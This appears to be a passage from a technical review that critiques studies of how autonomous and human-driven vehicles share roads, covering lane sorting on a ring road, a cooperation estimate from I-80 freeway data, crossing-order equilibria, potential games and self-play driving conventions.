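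Chen and colleagues report how far the full metric, 0.5B + H, exceeds the baseline at each moment. The difference is positive and grows during the run in almost every setting. The exception is the lightest traffic with 25% AVs. They suggest that vehicles with plenty of room can drive as fast as they like without sorting.

They also compare the improvement in the metric with the cooperation surplus that the one-shot model predicts at the same densities. The correlation is 0.53, and the fitted line is

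surplus (as a percentage of the road) = 3.18 + 2.34 × improvement

This is what we would expect if sorting were the physical form of the surplus, but density may explain much of the correlation. The predicted surplus depends only on how many vehicles of each class there are, not on where they are, and Chen and colleagues point out that the low-density observations cluster at the bottom left of the graph and the high-density ones at the top right. Anything else that grows with density would also correlate with the surplus, so comparing observations at similar densities would be a better test. The line also implies a surplus of about 3% where traffic is no better organised than in the baseline, so a predicted surplus doesn't mean that vehicles have found a way to use it.

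### More flow than the headways explain

The maximum flow rises by 90 vehicles per hour per lane with 25% AVs, by 130 with 50% and by 98 with 75%. It makes sense that the gain is largest at 50%, because when vehicles are randomly ordered, the number of AVs directly behind an HV is highest with equal numbers of each.

The size of the gains is harder to explain. With 50% AVs in random order, a quarter of all vehicles are AVs behind an HV. Complete separation would shorten each of their headways by 0.25 seconds, an average of about 0.06 seconds per vehicle. At 20 metres per second, the headways in the simulation allow a flow of roughly 2,200 vehicles per hour per lane, and at that flow the shorter headways would add about 90 vehicles per hour. In the simulation, flow rose by 130 vehicles per hour with only partial separation. By the same rough calculation, the gains with 25% and 75% AVs are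 also larger than complete separation would produce.

Effects other than the surplus probably contributed to the gain in flow. AVs that change lanes less often disturb traffic less, and AVs with high top speeds may spend less time behind slow HVs once the classes separate. Both effects could raise flow even without type sensitivity, where the one-shot model predicts no surplus. Chance may also play a part, since each flow measurement covers only 250 metres of road and 8 seconds. Repeating the experiment with AVs that follow HVs and other AVs equally closely would show how much of the gain is unrelated to the surplus.

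Speeds and flows fall below the baseline at some combinations of densities. This can't happen in an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Chen and colleagues attribute these cases to randomness, which the game leaves out but which affects both the learning runs and the baseline. They consider this variety of outcomes an advantage of the simulation.

The study's strongest result, which doesn't depend on the surplus, is that AVs increased the road's maximum flow while the average speed of HVs never fell more than 1% below the baseline. The AVs had no goal for the whole system and no reward for helping HVs. Many earlier designs improved traffic by giving AVs system-wide goals, often leaving the AVs worse off.

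Selfish learning does not always work this well. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) trained AVs on a motorway that a human-driven vehicle was trying to join. AVs rewarded only for their own results didn't let it merge safely. When the reward also included other vehicles' results, the AVs opened a gap, collisions fell, and the merging vehicle travelled about twice as far. A ring road has no merging traffic, so AVs there don't reach a particular spot where helping another vehicle slows them down.

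### Steady traffic and Nash equilibrium

Chen and colleagues say that traffic has reached a Nash equilibrium once it becomes steady. They rescale speeds and spacings to an average of 1, and require the variation in speed to stay below 0.2 and the variation in spacing below 0.35 for at least 20 seconds. They call this a relaxed criterion because vehicles keep following each other and changing lanes.

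But behaviour can be steady without being in equilibrium. If both drivers at the one-lane gap always yield, either could do better by going. In the mixed equilibrium of the same game, behaviour looks erratic, yet neither driver can gain by changing strategy. In the screenshots, traffic met the criterion at 451 seconds, when the platoons were still small and the HVs had not yet found their lanes, so meeting it doesn't even establish that the division of the road has settled.

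The levelling-off of rewards during training is not enough either. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022), a survey of games with very many similar players, points out that successive strategies can stop changing without having reached a Nash equilibrium. The direct test is to measure what a player could gain by deviating. In the definition that *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, player i's deviation gain is

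Δ_i = best expected reward i could get while the others keep their strategies − i's current expected reward

At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. An ε-Nash equilibrium allows each player a possible gain of at most ε, which makes it a more useful standard for noisy traffic.

Researchers can estimate the deviation gain without knowing where the equilibrium is. *NashPG* (2025), a study of learning in two-player games, does this in large games by freezing the learned strategy and training a new agent, called an exploiter, against it. On the ring road, researchers could freeze the shared network in every AV but one and train a new network for that AV. If it earned noticeably more reward than before, the traffic was not in equilibrium. Otherwise, the claim that the traffic was in equilibrium would be much stronger, though a better training method might still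 find a profitable deviation.

There is some reason to think the AVs would pass. Q-learning searches for better actions, and during training each AV occasionally makes a random move while the others act as usual. If such moves regularly increased its reward, the network should have learned to make them. But these are single moves, and an AV might gain only from a longer sequence of moves, such as overtaking a whole platoon. The network's estimates are also approximate, and it learned many of them while the other AVs were behaving differently.

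Testing only the AVs would still leave out half of the traffic. HVs follow a fixed rule, even when behaving differently would serve them better. An HV that could drive faster by staying left may still move right because it must keep right. The result is an equilibrium between the two classes only if HVs are also making their best response, and nothing in the simulation ensures that. The experiment is closer to one company tuning its fleet to drivers whose behaviour is fixed.

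The shared network raises a different problem. The simulated AVs change their behaviour together, as a class does in the road-share game, but each AV receives its own reward for each action. They are therefore neither a single player nor a set of drivers who each choose their own strategy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both the fixed rule and the single company as limits of the study. They suggest learning the HVs' lane changes from data on real drivers and simulating AVs from several manufacturers. Simulating several manufacturers would come close to testing for deviations, because a rival's AV could exploit the first fleet's behaviour.

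### Efficient compared with what?

Chen and colleagues test for Pareto efficiency by checking whether each class drives at least as fast as in the baseline. This is a test for a Pareto improvement, a weaker requirement than efficiency, which means that nobody is worse off than before and somebody is better off.

The worked road-share example shows that an outcome can pass the test and still be inefficient. Suppose that HVs keep to 58% of the road and AVs to 39%, with 3% unused. The HVs drive at 48.3 km/h and the AVs at 48.7 km/h. This outcome would pass because both classes are faster than in the baseline, the mixed state, where they drive at 47.5 km/h. It is inefficient because an equal split of the surplus gives the HVs 49.6 km/h and the AVs 50.6 km/h. The mixed state would also pass, since each class only has to be at least as fast as it is there.

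Chen and colleagues then loosen the test, because random variation makes exact comparisons difficult. A setting passes if neither class is slower than the baseline by more than a set tolerance. HVs stay within 1%, or about 0.15 miles per hour, in all twelve settings. AVs need a tolerance of 4%, which allows a loss of up to 1.5 miles per hour. Chen and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off and conclude that traffic reached a Pareto-efficient equilibrium in every setting.

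A 4% tolerance is large compared with the gains from separation. In the worked example, splitting the surplus equally makes HVs 4.4% faster and AVs 6.5% faster. A test that can't distinguish a 4% loss from no loss isn't precise enough to detect gains of this size.

The need for the tolerance also means that, in at least one setting, AVs trained to drive fast were slower than AVs following SUMO's ordinary rule. Chance might explain this, though Chen and colleagues attribute it to slight disturbances from controlling the AVs externally on a closed ring. If the loss is real, it counts against equilibrium as well as efficiency, because the AVs' company could get the baseline speed back by switching the network off, much as a class in the road-share game can by overbidding. The AVs may have given up some speed to avoid lane-change penalties, and could then be earning a higher reward while driving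 more slowly, but they would be playing a different game from the one whose equilibrium they are supposed to have reached.

### Why did the HVs get more of the surplus?

The one-shot model does not determine how the surplus is split, so Chen and colleagues estimate the split from the simulation. They calculate the speeds the model predicts for each value of λ, the HVs' share of the surplus, and pick the value whose predicted speeds are closest to the simulated ones. The estimate is λ = 0.6484, which leaves 35.16% of the surplus for AVs.

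This method assumes that traffic is in a separated equilibrium. It looks for the best λ between 0 and 1, and would produce one even for traffic that had never separated. Checking whether the mixed-state formula fits the same speeds less well would be more informative, but the study doesn't report that comparison. The fitted model's average error is 3.5 for HV speeds and 2.7 for AV speeds. Even if these are in kilometres per hour, they are large compared with the effect of λ. In the worked example, moving λ from 0 to 1 changes HV speeds by 4 km/h and AV speeds by less than 6 km/h.

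Chen and colleagues also find that maps of speed and flow from the simulation closely match those from the fitted model. Much of this agreement is expected, because the model uses the same car-following formula and type sensitivity as the simulation, and its λ comes from the simulated speeds. The maps of improvement over mixed traffic would be a harder test, and they agree less closely, although the boundary between gains and losses is in a similar place for some measures.

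They suggest that HVs get more of the surplus because AV passengers already enjoy benefits such as free time, less stress and lower fuel use, and so are less inclined to seek more from the road. This can't be the reason in their simulation, because it has no passengers and the network's reward depends only on speed and lane changes. The explanation might apply to a future market in which buyers choose how assertively their cars drive, but the experiment doesn't model one.

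They also infer that the two classes are similarly adaptable, because the fit worsens about equally on either side of the best λ. But almost any smooth curve looks symmetric near its lowest point, and this one shows only how the model's errors change with λ, not how readily vehicles adapt.

A simpler explanation is that λ measures road space rather than speed, and HVs need more space to speed up. An HV keeps a headway of 1.5 seconds, so it needs an extra 1.5 metres of road to drive 1 metre per second faster. An AV in a platoon needs only 1 extra metre. Averaged over the three AV shares in the study, the two classes are equally numerous. If both speed up by the same amount, we would therefore expect HVs to use about 60% (1.5/2.5) of the additional space. The estimate of 64.84% is not far above that.

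Equal gains are also plausible because lane changes tend to even out speeds. The different top speeds complicate this in light traffic, but they matter less when the road is crowded and most of the surplus is at stake. About five percentage points remain unexplained, which may be within the error of the fit. If the difference is real, it could come from the lane-change penalty, which makes AVs pass up small gains in speed that HVs would take, or from one class adapting faster than the other.

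## Does human traffic reach the efficient equilibrium?

Any two kinds of vehicle could gain from dividing a road if mixing them wastes space, so researchers can also look for the separated state among human drivers. Chen, Li and Zhang (2024) looked for it among cars and trucks on Interstate 80 in California in *Estimate Collective Cooperativeness of Driving Agents in Mixed Traffic Flow*. The study appeared in *Transportation Research Part B* in 2025 as *Evidence and Quantification of Cooperation of Driving Agents in Mixed Traffic Flow*.

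They conclude that traffic was in the efficient separated state 13.83% of the time. Chen and colleagues say in their later simulation paper that this work verified collective rationality in real traffic. That claim is too strong, because the reported surplus is larger than the model's equation allows, and chance could produce a similar percentage.

### The recording

The data come from the US government's Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) programme. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006), seven cameras on top of a 30-storey building filmed about 500 metres of the eastbound freeway in Emeryville on 13 April 2005. Software extracted each vehicle's position for every tenth of a second of footage. The recording covers 45 minutes between 4:00 and 5:30 p.m., from the build-up of congestion to its peak.

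Chen and colleagues use only lanes 2 to 4 of the six, where drivers mostly choose a lane to gain speed, as in the model. Lane 1 is for high-occupancy vehicles. In lanes 5 and 6, many drivers change lanes to enter or leave the freeway, and California law requires some trucks to stay there. But trucks make up only 1.85% of the traffic in lanes 2 to 4, compared with 3.44% in lanes 5 and 6.

To measure how drivers follow one another, Chen and colleagues select pairs of vehicles that stay in the same lane, one behind the other, for at least 60 seconds. They cut ten seconds from each end and discard moments of hard braking or acceleration. This leaves 1,907 pairs.

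| Following pair | Pairs | Records | Average seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind car | 1,830 | 938,571 | 51 |
| Car behind truck | 35 | 21,558 | 62 |
| Truck behind car | 39 | 4,012 | 10 |
| Truck behind truck | 3 | 1,297 | 43 |

All the study's inferences about how trucks follow trucks come from three pairs and about 130 seconds of driving. The figure for trucks behind cars is also odd, because a 60-second pair has 40 seconds left after trimming, and the acceleration filter would have to have removed most of what remained.

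### Inferring road shares from speeds

Nobody can see a road share in a video, so Chen and colleagues infer it from speed. In the model, a class that beats the mixed speed has more than its minimum road share. The inference has six steps:

1. Fit a curve for each class that gives its speed at each density when it follows its own kind. The density a driver experiences is 1 divided by the distance to the vehicle ahead. For trucks, the curve is u = u_f · e^(−k/k_c), where k is density, u_f is the speed on an empty road and k_c sets how quickly speed falls. The curve for cars has five parameters instead of two.
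2. Estimate how spacing changes behind the other class. The results are a2 = 0.4528 and b1 = 2.5996. At a given speed, a car takes up 2.2 times as much road behind a truck as behind a car, while a truck takes up only 0.38 times as much behind a car as behind a truck.
3. Take a snapshot of the road every half second, and record the density and average speed of each class.
4. Calculate the mixed speed u*, the minimum road shares and the cooperation surplus for those densities.
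5. Compare the observed speeds with u*. If neither class is slower than u* and at least one is faster, the snapshot counts as separated. If both travel at exactly u*, it counts as mixed. Otherwise, it counts as neither.
6. Using only the separated snapshots, find the surplus split λ whose predicted speeds are closest to the observed ones.

If u* is 15 mph, for example, a snapshot with cars at 16 mph and trucks at 17 mph counts as separated, but one with cars at 16 mph and trucks at 14 mph counts as neither.

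The "separated" label therefore describes speeds. Chen and colleagues don't check whether cars and trucks in those snapshots were in different lanes, or whether trucks were following other trucks.

### A surplus that usually goes unused

Chen and colleagues find a positive surplus at every density they observed, and the surplus is larger in lighter traffic. But only 13.83% of snapshots are in the separated state. If these figures are right, they support a cautious reading of the one-shot model, in which a positive surplus makes the efficient state possible but does not bring it about.

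The average surplus is 0.15 in the separated snapshots and 0.11 in the mixed ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that traffic separates only when the surplus is large enough. They call both states Pareto-efficient, but with a surplus of 0.11 the mixed snapshots would be examples of the inefficient equilibrium.

In the snapshots that count as neither, at least one class is slower than u*, so these snapshots are not equilibria of the one-shot game. Chen and colleagues explain that real drivers continually negotiate their speeds and don't always reach an equilibrium or stay in one.

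### Why trucks gain more for their numbers

The estimated split is λ = 0.8067, so cars get 80.67% of the surplus and trucks get 19.33%. The data contain 1,401 cars and only 39 trucks. Chen and colleagues count each truck as 1.5 cars because of its size, which makes trucks 4% of the traffic. Dividing each class's share of the surplus by its share of the traffic gives 4.82 for trucks and 0.84 for cars, where 1 would be proportional. Without the adjustment for size, each truck gains 8.6 times as much road as each car.

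Chen and colleagues suggest that trucks can claim space more aggressively because they are large and heavy, and that their longer headways may also contribute. The estimate can't separate these explanations. As in the simulation, λ may mostly reflect how much extra road each class needs to speed up. For trucks, that amount depends on a curve fitted to only three truck-behind-truck pairs.

The model's errors grow faster when λ rises above 0.8067 than when it falls below it. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that cars tolerate a smaller part of the surplus. However, trucks have so little road that losing some of it changes their density more than gaining the same amount would. This alone could make the errors grow faster on one side.

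### The surplus is too large for the equation

The reported averages of 0.15 and 0.11 don't fit the mixed-speed equation, A p1* + B p2* = 1. This equation requires the minimum shares to sum to at least 1/max(A, B), so

s ≤ 1 − 1/max(A, B)

Trucks are 39 of the 1,440 vehicles, or 2.7%. With the study's scaling parameters,

A = 0.973 + 0.027/0.4528 = 1.033

B = 0.973/2.5996 + 0.027 = 0.401

The surplus can therefore be at most about 0.032, less than a third of the lower reported average. This limit is on the high side because it ignores the road that trucks save by following cars closely. If a truck behind a truck takes up as much road as a car behind a car, the surplus is only about 0.015. If it takes up more than about twice as much, the surplus is negative and mixing is efficient.

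An uneven flow of trucks could explain part of the gap. A snapshot without trucks has no truck speed to compare with u*, so the usable snapshots probably contain more trucks than average. But trucks would have to make up at least 10% of vehicles in the mixed snapshots and 15% in the separated ones. Even then, the surplus could reach 0.15 only if a truck behind a truck needs less road than a car behind a car. Otherwise, it can't exceed 0.13 with any mix of vehicles.

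Details missing from the study, such as how the truck densities entered the calculation, may explain the rest of the discrepancy. One of the parameters may also be misprinted. The surplus figures are not reliable until someone resolves the discrepancy.

The discrepancy may also affect the 13.83% figure. For given densities and speed curves, if the surplus is too high, the mixed speed is too low. Both classes' speeds would then exceed the mixed speed too often, and too many snapshots would count as separated.

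The practical benefit also depends on the size of the surplus. Chen and colleagues multiply a surplus of 0.15 by a lane capacity of 2,200 vehicles per hour to get a gain of 330 vehicles per hour. With a surplus of 0.032, the gain would be about 70.

### Could chance produce 13.83%?

Suppose traffic is always mixed and the observed speeds vary only randomly around u*. If each class is equally likely to be above or below u*, and the two vary independently, both will be above it in 25% of snapshots. If their speeds tend to rise and fall together, the percentage will be higher. The reported 13.83% is below 25%, so it is not by itself evidence that drivers cooperate.

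The random variation is probably large. The scaled speed curves are off by an average of 4.58 mph for cars behind trucks and 6.46 mph for trucks behind cars. These errors are large for such slow traffic, because two vehicles that spend 60 seconds together on a 544-metre stretch can't average more than about 20 mph. Averaging over many cars reduces their error, but there are few trucks. If each of the 39 trucks took 90 seconds to cover the stretch, the average snapshot would contain 1.3 trucks. A lone truck can't follow another truck, so it is unclear what separation would mean in many of these snapshots.

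The result also depends on the study's tolerance for small differences in speed. Two measured averages will almost never both equal u* exactly, so no snapshots would count as mixed without some tolerance. Chen and colleagues state their tolerances in the simulation paper but give none for I-80. A wider tolerance would reclassify some separated snapshots as mixed.

Researchers could measure the effect of chance by randomly relabelling vehicles as cars or trucks, keeping the number of each the same, and repeating the analysis. Real labels should produce clearly more separated snapshots than random ones. Researchers could also infer each class's road share from its own speed, without assuming that the two shares sum to 1. If the model is right, the shares should sum to about 1 in the separated snapshots. The study assumes this sum when estimating λ, so its measure of how the surplus is divided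 depends on the model being correct.

### More lane changes, not fewer

On I-80, drivers changed lanes most often when traffic was in the separated state and least often when it was in neither state. Chen and colleagues suspect that active lane changing helps drivers use the full width of the road. In their simulation, by contrast, the AVs changed lanes less often as the classes separated.

The two results are compatible. The simulated HVs changed lanes more often, and all the drivers on I-80 were human. Sorting could require some vehicles to change lanes and others to stay in theirs.

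But density may explain the link between lane changing and separation. The separated state was more common at lower densities, where drivers also have more room to change lanes. Comparing snapshots at similar densities would help distinguish the two explanations. Chen and colleagues report that the differences in lane changing are statistically significant, but they count lane changes over one-minute intervals, and 45 minutes of data contain only 45 intervals that don't overlap. Snapshots half a second apart also show almost the same vehicles, so a test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence.

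### One afternoon of imperfect data

All the results come from one short stretch of one freeway, mostly in congestion. To test their estimate of λ, Chen and colleagues divided the separated snapshots they used for fitting into ten parts and repeatedly fitted the model to nine of them. They got similar estimates each time and take this as a sign that the model will transfer to other datasets. But all ten parts come from the same 45 minutes, so the test can't show how λ would differ on another road or another day.

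The recording itself has errors too. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, found problems that no cleaning of the published trajectories could fix. Coifman and Li (2024), in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*, returned to the original I-80 video and showed that neighbouring camera views overlapped slightly, which caused systematic errors in speed and acceleration wherever vehicles passed from one view to the next. Their new version of the first 15 minutes contains 23% more vehicles than the original.

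Chen and colleagues removed implausible accelerations and obvious errors by hand, but this could not restore missing vehicles, which make traffic look less dense than it is. Because the method compares speeds with a prediction based on density, missing vehicles could put snapshots in the wrong category. Coifman and Li have released their corrected data, so rerunning the analysis on those 15 minutes would be a natural first check.

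No one seems to have repeated the test on another set of trajectories. The 2026 follow-up by Zhou and colleagues, two of whom worked on the I-80 study, used language models that bargain instead of new traffic data. Much larger recordings are available. The German highD dataset covers about 110,500 vehicles over 16.5 hours, and 276 cameras along a freeway in Nashville have recorded about 600,000 vehicles over 47 hours. A convincing test would need a stretch of road where several trucks are usually present and free to choose their lanes.

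## Which equilibrium do learning cars reach at intersections and merges?

At an intersection or a merge, two vehicles need the same few metres of road at about the same time, so one has to go first. Either order can be an equilibrium, as at the one-lane gap, because a driver gains nothing by pulling out in front of a vehicle that won't stop or by waiting for one that has already stopped. Four vehicles whose paths all conflict can cross in 24 different orders.

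### Planners that pick different orders

Some planning software for AVs computes an equilibrium for all nearby vehicles and then follows its own car's part. It often finds only one equilibrium. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026), the passing order depends on the solver's parameters and starting trajectories. This does little harm in a simulator, where one solver moves every car. On a road, another car's software may start from different trajectories and compute a different passing order, and human drivers don't use a solver.

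Two vehicles collide if each follows the equilibrium in which it goes first, and both wait if each follows the one in which the other goes first. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026), which proposes a way for two vehicles to settle on the same equilibrium, cites news reports of autonomous vehicles in deadlock. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) tested robots carrying out different equilibria of the same game and found systematic problems, even when the robots could respond to events. It suggests that such mismatches might explain accidents in which one driver misjudges another's path or speed, though a driver can also misjudge a car by looking too late.

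### A car and a lorry

The order can also affect the total delay. Suppose a car and a lorry reach a junction together. Each cell below gives the car's delay and then the lorry's, in seconds, with a crash counted as 100.

| | Lorry goes | Lorry yields |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | 100, 100 | 0, 9 |
| Car yields | 3, 0 | 5, 11 |

Yielding delays the car by 3 seconds and the lorry by 9, because the lorry is slow to pull away. If both yield, each loses another 2 seconds while they sort out who goes. Both crossing orders are Pareto-efficient equilibria, but the total delay is 3 seconds when the lorry goes first and 9 when the car does. Among these pure equilibria, the price of anarchy is 9/3 = 3. Counting the 10 seconds each vehicle takes to drive through the junction raises the totals to 23 and 29 seconds and lowers the ratio to 1.26.

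Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2023), in *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging*, propose a merging planner that chooses the equilibrium with the lowest total cost. In simulated traffic at about 10 metres per second, it merged successfully in 95% of 200 trials, compared with 89% for a planner designed on the assumption that it could lead and others would respond, and 70% for an existing planner, EPSILON. But the surrounding cars followed a fixed rule, so the trials don't show that two such planners would choose the same equilibrium.

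That would require both planners to have similar estimates of the delays. If the car's planner estimated that yielding would delay the lorry by only 2 seconds, it would choose to go first, for an apparent total delay of 2 seconds. The lorry's planner, using the correct figure of 9 seconds, would also choose to go first. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020), the robot instead infers which equilibrium the humans around it have settled on and follows it, assuming that the humans already agree with one another.

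A mistake about the order can lead to a large loss. If the lorry goes with probability p, the car's expected loss is 100p if it goes and 5 − 2p if it yields. The car should go only if it is at least 95% sure that the lorry will yield. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an AV approaches a father and daughter who want to cross the street. The AV does best in the equilibrium where it keeps its speed and they wait, but even a small chance that they step out removes this advantage. If the AV slowed down while they waited, both sides would be far better protected and would lose little. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because an AV that was certain they would wait would have no reason to slow down.

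### Why step-by-step improvement ends at an equilibrium

In a potential game, one function tracks every player's gain from deviating. Whenever a single player changes its choice, the function, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost. The car and the lorry are playing such a game:

| Outcome | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry goes first | 0 | 3 |
| Car goes first | 6 | 9 |
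| Both yield | 11 | 16 |
| Both go | 97 | 200 |

For example, if both yield and the car then switches to going, its cost falls from 5 to 0 and the potential falls from 11 to 6.

If the vehicles take turns and each changes its choice only when this lowers its own cost, every change lowers the potential. None of the four outcomes can then recur, so the changes must stop. They stop only at a Nash equilibrium, where neither vehicle can gain by changing alone. The same argument works for any number of players with finitely many choices.

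The vehicles may still settle at the worse equilibrium. If both are yielding, whichever reconsiders first goes. The total delay is 3 seconds if the lorry goes first and 9 seconds if the car does. In the second case, the lorry could go first only if the car gave way, which would leave the car worse off. It also matters that the vehicles reconsider one at a time, because if both did so at once, they could switch back and forth between both yielding and both going.

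### How bad can the wrong order be?

*How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues, 2022) uses potential games to bound how inefficient an equilibrium can be. It models driving as a congestion game, a kind of potential game in which each player's penalty for using a resource grows as more players use it. The resources here are small squares of road at particular moments. A car uses the squares it covers and, at further "proximity levels", wider circles of squares around it. Two cars that pass close to each other therefore share resources and are penalized, even if they never touch. Each car also has penalties that depend only on its own trajectory, such as those for travel time and hard acceleration.

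Known results for congestion games then put a ceiling on the price of anarchy. If the cost of a resource rises in proportion to the number of cars using it, the ceiling is 2.5. If it rises with the square of that number, the ceiling is about 9.6. Zanardi and colleagues lower these ceilings by including personal costs. Suppose that each car's personal cost is at least α times its proximity cost, in every equilibrium and every optimum. Their formula for the proportional case then simplifies to

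price of anarchy ≤ (5 + 3α) / (2 + 3α)

This is 2.5 when α is 0 and 1.6 when α is 1, and it approaches 1 as α grows. Personal costs make the part that depends on other cars a smaller share of the total, much as the 10 seconds of driving time did for the car and the lorry.

The car and the lorry had a ratio of 3 before that time was added. This can exceed the first ceiling because that ceiling applies only when penalties are proportional to the number of cars on a square, and theirs rise more steeply. Under proportional penalties, two cars on the same square each receive only twice the penalty of one car alone, so a crash can't be much worse than a clear passage. Steeper penalties require higher powers of the number of cars, and the ceiling rises quickly with the power.

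#### Different training runs, different orders

Zanardi and colleagues also trained two to four simulated cars to cross an intersection and to merge. In decentralised training, each car had its own policy and learned from its own reward. In centralised training, a joint policy controlled all the cars, to approximate the best total outcome. Decentralised runs settled on different crossing orders, which Zanardi and colleagues call "driving cultures". The table gives the total cost of the worst equilibrium they found, divided by that of the best outcome they found.

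| | 2 cars | 3 cars | 4 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Merge | 1.41 | 1.16 | 1.27 |

By this measure, the worst order was 16% to 41% worse than the best outcome. The true ratios could be higher, because a handful of runs may miss both the worst equilibrium and the real optimum. At the intersection, the ratio falls as cars are added, but the number of runs that settled also falls, from eight to five. Fewer runs are less likely to include a very bad order, so the falling ratio may not mean that busier intersections are more efficient.

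Zanardi and colleagues treat a policy as an equilibrium once its total cost stops changing. As on the ring road, this test doesn't rule out a profitable deviation.

The ceilings also apply only to trajectories fixed in advance, whereas the trained cars react to one another. Reactions change which outcomes are equilibria, because a car can gain by pulling in front of another that brakes in response, but not in front of one committed to its trajectory. Zanardi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave a bound for reacting cars to future work. All their measured ratios are below 2.5, which is encouraging but does not test the theorem.

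### Designing rewards so that learning reaches an equilibrium

Yan and Liu (2025), in *Markov Potential Game Construction and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to extend the guarantee to cars that make many decisions in a row. In a Markov potential game, one function tracks how much any car's total discounted reward changes when that car alone changes its policy. If each car keeps adjusting its policy slightly in the direction that raises its own reward, they all increase the same function and end at an equilibrium.

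Yan and Liu's recipe builds each car's reward from two parts:

reward of car i = α × (own term) + β × (sum of pair terms with every other car)

Each car's own term depends only on that car's state and action. In the intersection test, it is −(speed − 5)², which penalises any departure from 5 metres per second. The pair term must be the same for both cars in a pair. In this test, it is −1/(distance + 0.01), which penalises being close. The potential is the sum of all the own terms, weighted by α, and all the pair terms, weighted by β, with each pair counted once.

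The cars' combined reward counts the penalty for closeness twice per pair, because both cars receive it, while the potential counts it only once. Even learning that finds the highest point of the potential may therefore miss the highest combined reward, and learning can also stop at a lower peak.

A more serious problem with the guarantee is that the proof assumes the other cars' trajectories stay the same when one car changes its policy. Yan and Liu justify this on the grounds that one car's controls don't physically move another car. But the trained policies take in every car's position, so the other cars do respond. Suppose one car speeds up and a second brakes to let it through. The second car's term gets worse, which lowers the potential, but the first car's reward doesn't include that term, so the change in the potential no longer matches the change in the first car's reward. The proof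 therefore works for trajectories fixed in advance, as Zanardi and colleagues' bound does, but not for the reacting cars in the experiments.

The experiments also raise the potential directly, using one network that sets the speeds of all three cars, so the cars in effect train as a team with a shared score. This is a reasonable way to design a driving policy, but it is weak evidence about how separate, self-interested learners would end up driving.

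#### When the other cars don't play along

Yan and Liu tested the trained car from 500 random starting positions at the intersection. It had no collisions when the other two cars used the learned policy or a first-come, first-served rule, and one when they drove at constant speed regardless of danger. They also trained a car alone, with the others always following the first-come rule. That car learned to rely on the others stopping, and it had 3 collisions with cars using the learned policy, none with first-come cars and 11 with constant-speed cars. The difference between 0 and 3 collisions could easily be chance, but the difference between 1 and 11 is unlikely to be.

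This advantage disappeared in a larger test. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, applied the same method to a car merging among eight others and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Behaviour of the other cars | Collisions per 500, trained as a game | Collisions per 500, trained alone | Average speed, trained as a game (m/s) | Average speed, trained alone (m/s) |
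|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0 | 0 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0 | 0 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| Constant speed | 15.4 | 15.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Neither kind of training helped much against cars that never react. Among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the game-trained car stayed safe but drove at about half the speed it reached among cars with its own policy. The car trained alone, which had learned among cars following that model, merged much faster but accelerated and braked about five times as hard.

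Yan and Liu also placed the merging car among recorded traffic from I-80. In 100 merges, neither the game-trained car nor the original human drivers had a collision, while the car trained alone averaged 3.6 collisions. The game-trained car kept a larger minimum distance than the humans, 11.5 metres compared with 9.5, and drove about 10% slower. Recorded drivers can't react to the merging car, so this test doesn't show how people would negotiate with it.

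### Conventions that cars learn from copies of themselves

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its partners improve as it does. Self-play has worked very well in two-player games such as Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. If training converges in such a game, the resulting strategy is safe against any opponent. This guarantee does not hold in driving, because a strategy that works well among copies may belong to a different equilibrium from the one human drivers follow.

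In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018), ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting one another. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Agents did well in their own group but earned much less when moved into a group with the other convention.

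They then also trained the agent to match a few recorded actions from the group it would later join. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough for it to learn to drive on the group's side of the road. Imitating those observations without self-play produced a poor driver. The observations worked because they only had to identify the convention, while self-play taught the agent how to drive within it.

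Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove a version of this for simple learners that alternate best responses, in two-player games where a player gains more from following a convention the more closely the partner follows it. Starting these learners from observed behaviour never shrinks the set of starting points that lead to the observed convention, and suitable observations enlarge it. The one-lane gap meets this condition because a convention there is that one particular driver goes and the other yields, and the first gains more from going the more reliably the second yields. The result therefore also covers who goes first, at least when two drivers each make a single choice.

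Some human driving conventions seem to arise without human examples. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained agents to reach their destinations quickly without colliding. Seven familiar behaviours emerged, including following lanes and obeying traffic signals, and imperfect perception and dense traffic were crucial to their emergence. This suggests that some road rules solve problems that any drivers would face. But left-hand and right-hand traffic are mirror images and flow equally well, so maximising flow gives no reason to prefer either.

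#### Self-play at scale

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust autonomy emerges from self-play*, took the approach much further with a system called Gigaflow. It trained a single policy for cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a huge number of parallel simulations, without human driving data. The resulting driving was robust and looked natural. However, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms as well as randomised conditions. The designers may therefore have made much of the choice between possible conventions.

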